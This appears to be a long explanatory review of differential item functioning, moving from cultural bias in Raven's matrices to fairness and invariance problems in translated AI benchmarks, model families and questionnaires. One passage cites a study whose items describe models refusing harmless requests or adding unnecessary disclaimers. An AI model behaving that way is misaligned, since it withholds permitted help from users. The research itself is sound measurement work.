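|---|---|---|
| Square, one dot, vertical stripes | Circle, two dots, vertical stripes | Triangle, three dots, vertical stripes |
| Circle, one dot, horizontal stripes | Triangle, two dots, horizontal stripes | Square, three dots, horizontal stripes |
| Triangle, one dot, diagonal stripes | Square, two dots, diagonal stripes | ? |

The answer is a circle with three dots and diagonal stripes. Each shape appears once in every row, the number of dots rises from left to right, and the stripes stay the same within a row.

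Gonthier divides the process of solving such an item into seven steps. They come from a 1990 model that Carpenter, Just and Shell based on eye movements, spoken reports and computer simulations. The table shows how the steps apply to the invented item.

| Step | What a practiced solver does | What another person may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look over the grid | Start at the top left and go along each row | Start on the right, or look first at whatever stands out |
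| 2. Break each figure into parts | See a shape, some dots and some stripes | See a single pattern |
| 3. Note the features of each part | Think "square, one dot, vertical" | Have no name for the shape, or ignore the exact number of dots |
| 4. Match parts in neighboring figures | Match shape with shape and dots with dots | Group the parts differently, because the same word covers several shapes |
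| 5. Compare the matched parts | See that the shape changes, a dot is added and the stripes stay the same | Overlook a difference, such as that between a pattern and its mirror image |
| 6. Work out the rules | Expect one more dot in each figure | Not realize that a row is an ordered sequence |
| 7. Build and choose the answer | Combine all three rules | Forget one rule, or choose an answer with an eye-catching feature |

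Words can help at several of these steps. One person in the 1990 study, thinking aloud, named a diamond, a square and a triangle and described their lines as vertical, horizontal and oblique. The researcher Irvine filmed children in Central Africa working on Raven's matrices and saw them silently forming words. Some said they were using English and some their own language, but most mixed the two.

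A name also makes a shape easier to remember. Himba, a language of Namibia, had no words for circle, square or triangle when researchers studied its speakers, who found regular shapes no easier to learn than irregular ones. In the invented item, someone who can think "triangle" has less to keep in mind than someone who must remember a figure with three corners. But people may also name shapes out of habit, so the films do not prove that the children needed words to find the answers.

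The best evidence for any single step concerns the direction in which people look. People who read from left to right tend to scan pictures that way, and readers of Arabic and Hebrew tend to do the opposite. An Arabic reader who starts each row of the invented item on the right will see three dots, then two, then one. In the bottom row, this person will see the gap before the figures that lead up to it.

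Piswanger tested this kind of item in 1975 with high school students in Nigeria and Togo who had been educated in Arabic. They differed most from Austrian students on items whose rules ran horizontally. This is stronger evidence of a cultural effect than a low average score would be, because reading direction should affect those items in particular. Some users of Raven's matrices in Arabic-speaking countries have printed the items in mirror image.

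Gonthier acknowledges that nobody knows how much each of these influences matters. Much of the evidence comes from groups with very little exposure to pictures. In one Ethiopian study, people sniffed, crumpled and tasted the paper but ignored the drawings on it. Gonthier argues that familiarity with pictures is a matter of degree, so smaller effects could occur between groups in the same country. This is plausible, but an effect that is large in a remote village could be negligible between two groups of pupils in the same city.

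### Practice and pace

People may do better on a new test simply because they have taken many tests before. In *On the meaning of cross-cultural differences in simple cognitive measures*, van de Vijver (2008) gave five computer tasks to 35 secondary school pupils in Zimbabwe and 35 in the Netherlands. After a day of practice, they repeated the tasks eight times over four days. In the simplest task, they pressed a button when a square turned black, and the two groups were about equally fast. In a harder one, they saw five patterns and had to find the one without a match. The Dutch pupils were about 0.9 seconds faster at first but, according to van de Vijver's fitted curves, only about 0.4 seconds faster by the last round.

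Practice therefore mattered more for the Zimbabwean pupils. This does not prove bias, since people who start slowly have more room to improve. Differences in social background and short-term memory could statistically account for the gaps, but the two groups' backgrounds barely overlapped, so adjusting for background was almost the same as adjusting for country.

Van de Vijver also describes an earlier experiment with primary school pupils in Zambia, Surinam and the Netherlands. The Zambian pupils scored lowest on a first reasoning test and improved the most on a second. Even those who received no training in between improved, which suggests that they learned how to take the second test by taking the first.

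Time limits can add to the problem, because people differ in whether they prefer to work fast or carefully. The Viennese Matrices Test, which resembles Raven's, normally has a 25-minute limit. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe an experiment in which researchers removed the limit for first-year university students in Austria and Chile. More than 90 percent of the Austrians still finished within 25 minutes, but only 55 percent of the Chileans did. With unlimited time, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly. Under the usual limit, the Chileans might have seemed worse at reasoning when they were only slower. The experiment does not explain why they took longer, though attitude or practice could be the reason.

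### Low scores in Indian government schools

Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026), in *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, analyzed the scores of 1,752 children aged 8 to 11 in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna who had taken the 36-item version of Raven's matrices for young children. By the existing Indian norms, 78.5 percent scored in the bottom tenth, which corresponds to an IQ of 80 or less.

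Those norms came from only 338 children, all at private schools and all able to read, write and speak English. About 94 percent of their parents had a diploma or a degree. The government school children came from much poorer families, and only three said English was their first language. About two-thirds of Indian pupils attend government schools, so the norms do not represent most of the country's children.

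Vogelzang and colleagues used the 1,752 children's scores to calculate new norms. An average child in this group now gets a standard score of about 100, and teachers can tell which pupils are struggling compared with others like them. But new norms only change what a score is compared with, so they cannot show whether the items work the same way for both kinds of pupils.

The data also cannot show why the government school children scored lower, because they differed from the private school children in income, parents' education, schooling and language. The researchers had only total scores, so they could not test any item for DIF. Misunderstood instructions are probably not the main cause, because assistants gave the instructions whenever they could in the language each child knew best, mostly Hindi or Telugu.

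The researchers argue that low scores in groups like this one reflect bias in the test and not an innate difficulty with reasoning. But better schools and more practice with shapes may have made the private school children better at this kind of reasoning. The difference would then be impact, even though it wouldn't be innate.

About a year later, 629 of the children took the test again, and their average rose from 18.5 to 21.4 points. In the full sample, children who were a year older scored only about 0.6 points higher, so age alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Practice probably helped, and another year of school may have too. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed similar children who took the test for the first time in the second year.

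### The case for abstract figures

Removing words from a test removes much of the language burden. Tellegen and Laros report that immigrant children in the Netherlands do better on the SON tests than on traditional intelligence tests, which rely more on vocabulary and school knowledge. Their SON scores are also unrelated to how long they have lived in the country, unlike the army scores of immigrants in 1918. If the test required much Dutch, children who had just arrived should do worse.

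A wordless test can be harder than a verbal one. Gonthier describes Ugandan students who did adequately on a verbal test of abstract thinking but had considerable trouble copying designs with colored blocks. An examiner can translate a question into a local language more easily than a drawing or a set of blocks. Wordless tests may therefore help most when the groups have had similar schooling and differ mainly in language, as immigrant and native pupils in the same school often do.

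A group's low average score does not by itself show that a test is unfair, as Tellegen and Laros point out. Researchers have long disagreed about how to interpret such scores. Van de Vijver and Tanzer cite Arthur Jensen, who argued that group differences on tests like Raven's reflect real differences in ability, and Jane Mercer, who argued that unequal familiarity with such tests distorts the comparison.

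### Which problems would show up as DIF?

Van de Vijver and Tanzer distinguish between item bias, which affects particular questions, and method bias, which comes from the way people take the test and usually shifts the average score. Only item bias is easy to find with the methods described earlier.

| Source of the problem | Where it would probably appear |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar object | DIF in the items that show it |
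| A drawing convention, such as depth | DIF in the items that use it |
| Reading direction | DIF in items with horizontal rules |
| Shapes without a short name | DIF in items with many such shapes |
| Confusing instructions | DIF in the first items if the confusion soon clears up, otherwise a shift over the whole test |
| Little practice with tests | A shift over most of the test, perhaps larger on complex items |
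| A slower pace | DIF in the last items if people run out of time, or a broad shift if every item has its own limit |

Whether a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis finds the biased items depends on the mix of items in the test. If 36 of 40 matrix items have horizontal rules, a group that reads from right to left will be at a disadvantage on nearly the whole test. The analysis may then flag the other four items as too easy for that group and miss the 36 that cause the disadvantage.

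Removing the flagged items can also damage a test. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe a comparison of American and Nigerian students on the Cattell Culture Fair Intelligence Test, which uses abstract figures. The researchers removed 24 of its 46 items because they showed bias or did not fit the Rasch model. The remaining 22 may cover too little of the ability the test was designed to measure.

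## What are the groups, and what is equal ability, when the test-takers are AI models?

Frank and Pietro, the two imaginary recruits, belonged to different groups because they spoke different languages. An AI language model can answer the same question in both English and Swahili, so one test-taker can be in both groups. Other studies compare models with people, or one developer's models with another's. Anyone who looks for differential item functioning (DIF) among models must decide what the groups are and what it means for their members to be equally able.

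### Three ways to form the groups

| Comparison | Groups | Ability to hold equal | Usual basis for matching | Assumption most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark in two languages | The same models, answering each version | Skill at the task, perhaps including skill in the language | Anchor items | Both versions call on the same ability |
| Models and people | Models on one side, people on the other | An ability that both have | Score on the other items | The test measures that ability in both |
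| Two families of models | Models from each family or developer | General capability, or a tendency such as refusing harmful requests | Total score or an IRT estimate | The test-takers are independent, and one ability explains their answers |

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares language versions of a test. In such a comparison, the group is a testing condition, not a kind of test-taker. Having the same models take both versions removes the selection problem that made the Beta's language groups hard to compare. A model can also start each version with no memory of the other, so practice does not favor whichever comes second.

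The analyst should then compare each model with itself. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this with questionnaires, pairing each Chinese answer with the same model's English answer to the same item. The study does not call the shifts DIF because it did not adjust them for a latent trait, and without that adjustment a shift on one item might only reflect a shift on all of them.

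Comparisons of models with people, such as the one by Zeinfeld and colleagues, need scores that overlap. If students score between 5 and 15 on a 20-item test and every model scores at least 17, no student can be matched with a model. The choice of people also matters, because a question might show DIF between chatbots and eighth-graders but not between chatbots and mathematics teachers. *PATCH* (2024) criticizes many benchmarks for leaving unclear which human population they compare a model with.

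Models also find different questions hard than people do. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested whether 18 models could replace people in trials of new exam questions, and found none reliable enough. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews similar attempts. Models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

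### Is skill in Swahili part of the ability?

Suppose equally able models answer two mathematics questions, A and B, in English and in Swahili. Most questions in the benchmark behave like A.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in English | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate in Swahili | 60% | 35% |
| Increase in difficulty, in logits | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| DIF if the ability is mathematics alone | 1.0 | 2.0 |
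| DIF if the ability is mathematics in Swahili | 0 | 1.0 |

If the benchmark is meant to measure mathematics alone, skill in Swahili is a nuisance, like Pietro's unfamiliarity with tennis. The models know the same mathematics whichever language they answer in, so the whole increase in difficulty is bias. If the benchmark is meant to measure how well models do mathematics in Swahili, they really are less able in Swahili. The typical increase of 1.0 logit is then impact, and only question B has DIF.

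Testing the same models in both languages can therefore reveal a disadvantage that affects every item, which no analysis of the Beta's answers could do. But this assumes that a model's mathematical ability is the same in both languages. That seems a safe assumption for a person who speaks both fluently. It is less safe for a model, which may have learned most of its mathematics from English text. If such a model does worse in Swahili, it is unclear whether it has an ability it cannot use in that language or has less ability there.

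The right definition of equal ability depends on the purpose. A school in Kenya that wants a tutor for Swahili-speaking pupils needs to know how well a model does mathematics in Swahili. A researcher studying whether a new training method improves reasoning may want to set language aside. Briggs lists an unintended dimension as one possible cause of a gap between groups, but no one can tell whether skill in Swahili is unintended until the benchmark's makers say what they meant to measure.

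Dhar and colleagues think matching on ability is ill-defined in this setting because the language itself affects how well models do overall, so they use anchor items instead. Using anchor items removes the typical increase in difficulty and leaves the extra difficulty of questions like B, but it does not show whether the typical increase is bias or impact.

Models probably also differ in how much a change of language lowers their scores. The questions might be only 0.2 logits harder in Swahili for a model trained on plenty of Swahili text, but 2 logits harder for another model. If these two models scored equally in English, they would score very differently in Swahili, and no single correction would suit both.

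### How many test-takers are there?

The usual significance tests assume that test-takers of equal ability answer independently of one another, but AI models often derive from the same base model. Developers train a base model on a huge collection of text, and then they or others fine-tune it, which means training it further on more specific material. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few base models.

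Suppose a study tests 100 models, ten from each of ten base models. If models with the same base share half of the variation that ability doesn't explain, the standard formula for clustered samples makes the 100 models equivalent to about 18 independent ones. A DIF estimate with an apparent z of 2.8 would then have a corrected z of about 1.2, well short of significance. If every model in a family comes from one base, researchers cannot tell whether a difference is typical of the developer's methods or an accident of one training run, even if they test a thousand models from that family.

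Independent models are scarce. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on a safety benchmark. The researchers warn that shared training methods within each company may inflate the DIF they found. By comparison, Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, left out any school-test question that fewer than 100 girls or 100 boys had answered.

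Item response models also become less reliable when few AI models are tested. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. Traditional estimation methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and the faster methods could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few AI models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

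Running each model many times does not solve the problem. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Running one model a thousand times shows precisely how often it succeeds but reveals nothing about other models, just as testing Frank a thousand times would reveal nothing about other English speakers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each questionnaire item to 25 models 30 times, then weighted the answers so that each model counted once, which made the sample size 25 rather than 750.

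It can even be unclear where the test-taker ends. Many models work inside a scaffold, software that lets them use tools or recover from errors. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out in its textbook that an estimate of a model's ability then partly reflects the scaffold. If one company's scaffold retries failed programs and another's does not, coding questions that usually take two attempts may seem to show DIF between the companies' models.

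### Questions that a model has seen before

A model's training text may include the benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose two equally able families of models would each solve a question half the time, but one has memorized the answer and gets it right 95 percent of the time. The question is then 2.9 logits easier for that family, more than four times the usual threshold for large DIF.

This is genuine DIF. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists such contamination, along with formatting quirks, among the influences on scores that are unrelated to the intended ability. But if a family has memorized the whole benchmark equally well, its models just look more able. If it has memorized most of the questions, the few new ones may look biased against it. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a coding benchmark whose scores are real and reproducible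 but vary because of memorization, not coding skill.

Memorization can also make a good translation look bad. Benchmark makers often write questions in English first, and the English version may be in a model's training text when the Swahili version is not. A model that has memorized the English answer might be right 95 percent of the time in English and 50 percent in Swahili, even if the translation is perfect and the model reads both languages equally well.

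### Equal in what respect?

So far each test-taker has had a single ability, θ. But two models with the same total score may be good at different things. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of law and chemistry questions. One family of models correctly answers 80 percent of the law questions and 40 percent of the chemistry questions, and another does the reverse. Both score 60 percent overall, so the analyst treats them as equally able, and every question seems to show DIF. Wallin and Huang explain that questions can seem to show DIF in this way even if each one works identically for test-takers who are equal on all the relevant abilities.

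Stewart and colleagues found signs of this in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing. They analyzed 81 models' responses to 398 requests of three kinds: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They fitted several statistical models to 80 percent of the data and used them to predict the rest. The best one with a single tendency to refuse gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72 percent, compared with 77 percent for one with a separate tendency for each kind of request.

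When the researchers matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall refusal, the Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 13 requests for DIF. When they matched the models separately within each kind of request, it flagged one. Most of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from combining different behaviors in one score. Whether a model reproduces a protected text, for example, probably depends largely on whether it memorized the text. But the narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies, because it used the same requests the researchers were testing.

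Even when a test measures a single ability, two scoring methods can differ on which models are equal. Suppose two questions are equally difficult, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. If one model solves only the first question and another solves only the second, they have the same accuracy, but two-parameter item response theory (IRT) gives the first model a higher ability estimate. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that researchers should state which theory of ability they are using, since accuracy and IRT define ability differently.

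### Can a benchmark rank models without measuring an ability?

Sühr and colleagues argue that we cannot assume measurement invariance even between language models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. By their count, it has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If fine-tuning raises a model's success rate by 5 percentage points in law and lowers it by 25 points in chemistry, the model gains about 88 correct answers and loses about 76. Its total score rises, but it would be odd to conclude that its general intelligence has too.

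Every model faces the same unequal numbers of questions, so those numbers are not themselves a failure of invariance. The argument about fine-tuning is stronger, because developers fine-tune their models on different material and to different degrees. If two models have equal general ability and only one has had extra training in law, that model is more likely to answer a law question correctly, which is DIF by definition.

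The argument shows why invariance might fail but not how badly. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five families of models on MMLU and four other benchmarks. They adjusted for differences in capability along 8 to 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark. They also split the models into two halves by owner, the account that had published them, and analyzed each half separately. On MMLU, each family's remaining advantages on particular questions had a typical correlation of 0.50 between the halves, so they were not just noise. Some could still be differences in capability that the adjustment missed, and a family label mixes architecture, training data and training methods.

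The best reply to Sühr and colleagues is that a ranking can be useful without being a measurement. One model can answer more MMLU questions correctly than another whether or not a general ability explains the difference. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) suggests that benchmark makers usually think this way. They seem to treat their questions as a sample of the tasks that make up a skill, while test developers treat answers as effects of an underlying trait. If there is no underlying trait, models cannot be matched on it, so there is no DIF to find.

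Models' rankings can also stay stable when their scores change. Sühr and colleagues cite a study that recreated the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The models' accuracy changed, but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that such rankings help researchers track progress, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of intelligence. They add that rankings are stable across tasks only among models trained on the same data.

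Zheng and Yang tested how much family DIF affects rankings by rescoring the models on the half of each benchmark's questions with the least DIF. Only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of all pairs of models from different families changed order. But among pairs originally within one percentage point of each other on MMLU, 41 percent changed order, compared with 16 percent for a similar half chosen at random. Three of the other four benchmarks showed the same pattern. The reply therefore works well for large gaps within a benchmark, but a lead of less than a point may depend on which questions the benchmark happens to include.

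### Personality questionnaires

Sühr and colleagues mainly argue against giving human tests to models, and much of their evidence comes from personality questionnaires. A model's average score may look human even if the model gives every statement the same rating. If it always chooses 4 out of 5, for example, its average is 3, because half of the statements describe the opposite of the trait and a 4 on those is scored as a 2.

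Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire 100 times. On 18 items it gave the same answer every time. For an item about being inventive, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.60 in a sample of 470 people. Open-mindedness explained about 6 percent of the variation in GPT-4's answers and 36 percent in people's. The researchers conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality.

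This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 100 runs of one model should differ less in personality than 470 people do. The loadings are standardized, so they shrink when a group varies less on the trait. If the item worked identically in both groups but the runs varied only a third as much as the people, the loading would fall from 0.60 to about 0.24. A sample of different models would be a better test.

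Other studies do compare several models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models were given the demographic details of particular people and answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as those people would. Between any two models, 16 to 22 items had significantly different loadings, so metric invariance failed even though the models worked from the same descriptions. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four models answered a depression questionnaire as imaginary men and women. Some items showed DIF by gender, but not in the pattern found in human data.

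Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models questionnaires in eight languages. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English scores by 5 to 20.2 percent. As with the Beta, the averages cannot show whether these differences are DIF or impact.

To test whether human questionnaires fail because they ask about the wrong traits, Contreras wrote 300 items about the behavior of models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' answers formed five factors that reappeared almost unchanged when Contreras split the data in half. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' behavior, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions.

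## Do translated AI benchmarks keep the same item difficulties?

Translated AI benchmarks keep only roughly the same item difficulties. Questions that are hard for AI models in English tend to be hard in translation too, but many become noticeably harder or easier relative to the rest of the benchmark. Dhar and colleagues found such shifts, called differential item functioning (DIF), in 48 percent of the translated mathematics questions they tested and 32 percent of the general-knowledge questions. Both figures rest on assumptions that may fail, especially for Swahili. Some of the shifts come from mistakes by translators or by the software that reads the models' answers.

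### Two benchmarks and about 100 models

For MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), professional translators put 250 word problems from the English benchmark GSM8K into ten other languages. Every answer is a number. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) extended the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU to 42 languages. They started with Google Translate, and professional and volunteer reviewers then edited the questions in 15 languages. For ten others, including Swahili and Yoruba, they used a human translation that OpenAI had released.

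Dhar and colleagues gave MGSM to 102 models in all 11 languages, and 400 Global MMLU questions to 103 models in seven languages. The models were openly available and much smaller than the leading models, with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers then fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter IRT models separately in each language.

### Do hard questions stay hard?

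To see whether the languages ranked the questions in the same order, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. On MGSM it was 0.544 for difficulty but only 0.185 for discrimination. Even these numbers flatter the agreement a little, because 11 completely unrelated rankings would produce a W of about 1/11, or 0.09. For *m* languages, W converts into the average correlation between two languages' rankings:

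average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Knowing which MGSM questions best separate strong models from weak ones in one language therefore barely helps predict which do so in another. Noise is not the main reason, because when the researchers split the models into two random halves and compared discriminations within a single language, the correlation was 0.61.

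Item difficulty carried over best between related languages. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Related languages also raised the overall agreement, although moderate agreement remained without them. When Dhar and colleagues removed all the Indo-European languages, the average correlation, calculated with the formula above, fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM, where five languages were left, and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU, where only Japanese, Chinese and Swahili were left. They saw W rise slightly on MGSM, from 0.544 to 0.560, and concluded that the agreement did not depend on the Indo-European languages. But for the same average correlation, W is higher when there are fewer rankings.

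Moderate agreement can be enough for some purposes. Running a large benchmark is expensive, so developers sometimes use IRT to pick a smaller set of informative questions. The researchers picked half of the questions using data from one language and checked whether that half ranked new models correctly in another. With the one-parameter model, the typical correlation with the full ranking was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. With the three-parameter model, which also uses discrimination and guessing, it fell to 0.73 on Global MMLU. Picking questions by the models' average accuracy worked as well as the one-parameter model, so this task doesn't require IRT.

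### How many questions shift?

For the DIF analysis, the researchers compared each translation with English. As anchors, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages (63 of the 250 on MGSM). They took each remaining question's increase in difficulty, subtracted the anchors' average increase, and tested whether the result differed from zero. If every question were 2 logits harder in a language, that language would therefore show no DIF.

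On average across MGSM's ten translations, 48.3 percent of the 187 tested questions had significant DIF. The rate ranged from 34 percent in one language to 63 percent in both Swahili and Telugu. The average shift in difficulty, ignoring direction, was 1.14 logits, almost twice the usual threshold for large DIF in human tests. If half of the models at some level of ability solve a question in English, only 24 percent of equally able models will solve a translation that is 1.14 logits harder (σ(−1.14) is about 0.24), and 76 percent will solve one that is 1.14 logits easier.

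The table gives the results for Global MMLU. The last column shows what a 50 percent success rate in English would become if the question were harder by each language's average shift.

| Language | Tested questions with DIF | Average shift, in logits | Success rate after such a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.05 | 26% |
| French | 22% | 1.12 | 25% |
| German | 25% | 1.33 | 21% |
| Chinese | 26% | 1.42 | 20% |
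| Japanese | 27% | 1.41 | 20% |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.67 | 6% |

The average over the six languages is 31.8 percent, but Swahili raises it a lot. Without Swahili it would be 24 percent.

Part of every average shift is due to chance, because random errors cannot cancel out when the average ignores the direction of each shift. With about 100 models, a stable question of medium difficulty would still appear to shift by roughly 0.2 logits, and very easy or very hard ones by more.

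### Are the anchors really stable?

The 48.3 percent applies only to the questions the researchers tested. If all 63 anchors are fair, about 90 of MGSM's 250 questions, or 36 percent, have DIF in a typical language. But the researchers chose the anchors because they looked stable in the same data being analyzed, and then assumed that the anchors were stable.

A stable rank does not guarantee a stable difficulty either. The hardest question in the benchmark could become 3 logits harder in Swahili and still be the hardest. Questions at the top and bottom of the ranking can move in only one direction, so their ranks tend to vary less. The anchors therefore probably include too many very easy and very hard questions, whose difficulties are the least certain.

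If the anchors are 1 logit harder in Swahili on average and all the other questions are 2 logits harder, every tested question will seem to have 1 logit of DIF in the same direction. Swahili's 69 percent could partly reflect an error like this. The direction of the shifts would help show whether it does, but Dhar and colleagues report only their size.

Guessing could also inflate the Swahili figure, because the DIF analysis, like the one for the translated science exams, used a Rasch model. This could happen if all questions were 2 logits harder in Swahili and models guessed among four options when they did not know the answer.

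| | Success rate in English | Success rate in Swahili | Increase in difficulty according to the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question | 80% | 45% | 1.6 logits |
| Harder question | 34% | 26% | 0.4 logits |

The harder question was already close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so its score could not fall much further. A Rasch analysis would therefore show a difference of 1.2 logits between the two questions, even though the change of language affected them equally. The larger the overall loss in a language, the more false DIF of this kind appears. MGSM does not have this problem because its answers are open-ended, but differences in discrimination between questions can cause similar false DIF there.

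The usual significance test for a difference between two item difficulties assumes that separate groups took the two versions, but here the same models took both. A model that unexpectedly solves a question in English will often solve it in Japanese too, so the errors in the two difficulties are correlated. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.30, while the usual formula gives 0.42. The usual test would then miss some real DIF. However, many of the models probably share a base model, which makes the test find DIF too easily, as the earlier example of 100 related models showed. The net effect of these two problems is unknown.

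A control experiment would help with these problems. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which examines social bias in models, points out that studies comparing languages rarely report how large a difference the same procedure finds within one language. For MGSM, one could reword the problems in English, give both English versions to the same models, and run the same DIF analysis. If 15 percent of the reworded questions showed DIF, translation would explain much less than 48 percent.

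Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular questions, not whole languages, so benchmark makers could fix it by retranslating or removing those questions. But their analysis cannot rule out a problem that affects a whole language, because subtracting the anchors' average would remove it. Repairing questions one at a time sounds practical for Spanish, where 21 percent are affected, but for Swahili it would mean rewriting most of the benchmark.

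### Why do science questions agree best and shift most?

On Global MMLU, the ranking of questions by difficulty was more consistent across languages in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and medicine, where Kendall's W averaged 0.647, than in the other four areas, where it averaged 0.564. Dhar and colleagues suggest that reasoning and well-defined facts translate better than culturally situated knowledge. Yet STEM also had the highest rate of DIF, at 45.1 percent, while the humanities had the lowest, at 23.5 percent.

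The two findings can both be true because ranks don't show how far apart the difficulties are. If three questions have difficulties of −3, 0 and 3 logits, shifting any one of them by 1 logit leaves their order unchanged, but the same shift can change the order if the difficulties are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. STEM questions may cover a wider range of difficulty, from basic arithmetic to college physics.

DIF may also be easier to detect in STEM questions. When nearly all models get a question right, or nearly all get it wrong, its difficulty can't be estimated precisely, so only a very large shift will be significant. Less predictable answers usually provide more information about difficulty. The one-parameter model's average misfit per answer, which is higher when answers are harder to predict, was about 0.22 for STEM and 0.16 for the humanities. The results for business questions and MGSM also fit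 this explanation. Business questions had a larger average shift than STEM questions (1.84 logits against 1.66), but only 33 percent of them had significant DIF. MGSM had smaller shifts than Global MMLU, but more of them were significant, and its misfit was more than twice as high.

These results are therefore weak evidence that STEM questions translate either badly (the 45 percent) or well (the agreement in rank). A better comparison would count the questions in each subject whose difficulty shifts by more than a fixed amount, after allowing for noise.

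### Culture-bound questions

Questions about American life could plausibly cause much of the DIF. Singh and colleagues asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 of MMLU's English questions, with at least three people reviewing each. The annotators judged that 28 percent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to a single region, 64.5 percent concerned North America and 20.4 percent Europe.

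Such questions made up 68 percent of the humanities sample but only about 3 percent of the STEM sample. The humanities have about half as much DIF as STEM, so these questions are unlikely to be its main source. Content that would be unfair to a human group may cause little DIF here because the same models take both versions. A student in Germany may never have studied American law, but a model that read about it in training can still use that knowledge when the question is in German.

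A translated benchmark can be a poor guide even if its items keep the same difficulties. A high score on questions about the US Constitution, translated into Swahili, is weak evidence that a model can answer a Kenyan's questions about Kenyan law. Comparing item difficulties would not reveal this problem, because the questions about Kenyan law are not in the benchmark.

Singh and colleagues also compared the ranking of 14 models on all 2,850 questions with their rankings on two subsets. The ranking changed more on the 792 culturally sensitive questions (5.7 changes per language, on average) than on the other 2,058 (3.4). But those other questions make up 72 percent of the full set, so their ranking was bound to be closer to the full ranking. The sensitive questions also give a noisier ranking because there are fewer of them.

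### When the translation asks a different question

A mistranslation can change a question's answer or leave the question without one. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found such errors in MGSM, even though professionals had translated it. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) also found them in EU20, five English benchmarks that the commercial service DeepL translated into 20 European languages. The table gives examples from both.

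| Benchmark and language | English original | Meaning of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM, German | An orange costs 5 less than a watermelon | An orange costs 5 times less |
| MGSM, German | How many girls are not in the girl scouts? | How many girls are in the girl scouts? |
| MGSM, German | Round prices to the nearest dollar | Round prices up |
| GSM8K, Slovenian | Feet and cubic feet | Meters and cubic meters |
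| MMLU, French | Morally wrong | Factually false |
| ARC (school science), Danish | A shorter stopping distance | A shorter stopping time |

A model that reads the German correctly will get the first three questions wrong. But not every translation error matters. Another German question had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and most models inferred the intended meaning.

To estimate how translation errors affect scores, Thellmann and colleagues took 651 translated questions from EU20 and had several AI models mark the errors. They compared eight models' answers to questions with and without errors, adjusting for whether the same model had solved the English original. When GPT-5.2 marked the errors, the models' success rate was 6.8 percentage points lower on questions with at least one error. Since 63 percent of the answers were to such questions, errors lowered the overall score by about 4.3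 points. GPT-5.2's marks agreed only moderately with those of professional translators, but four other automatic markers led to broadly similar estimates.

The researchers also conclude that translation errors hardly change the ranking of models, but their method nearly guarantees this result. Their statistical model gives translation errors the same effect on every AI model's log odds of a correct answer, so removing the errors raises all the predicted scores by similar amounts. If errors hurt weak models more than strong ones, this calculation would not show it.

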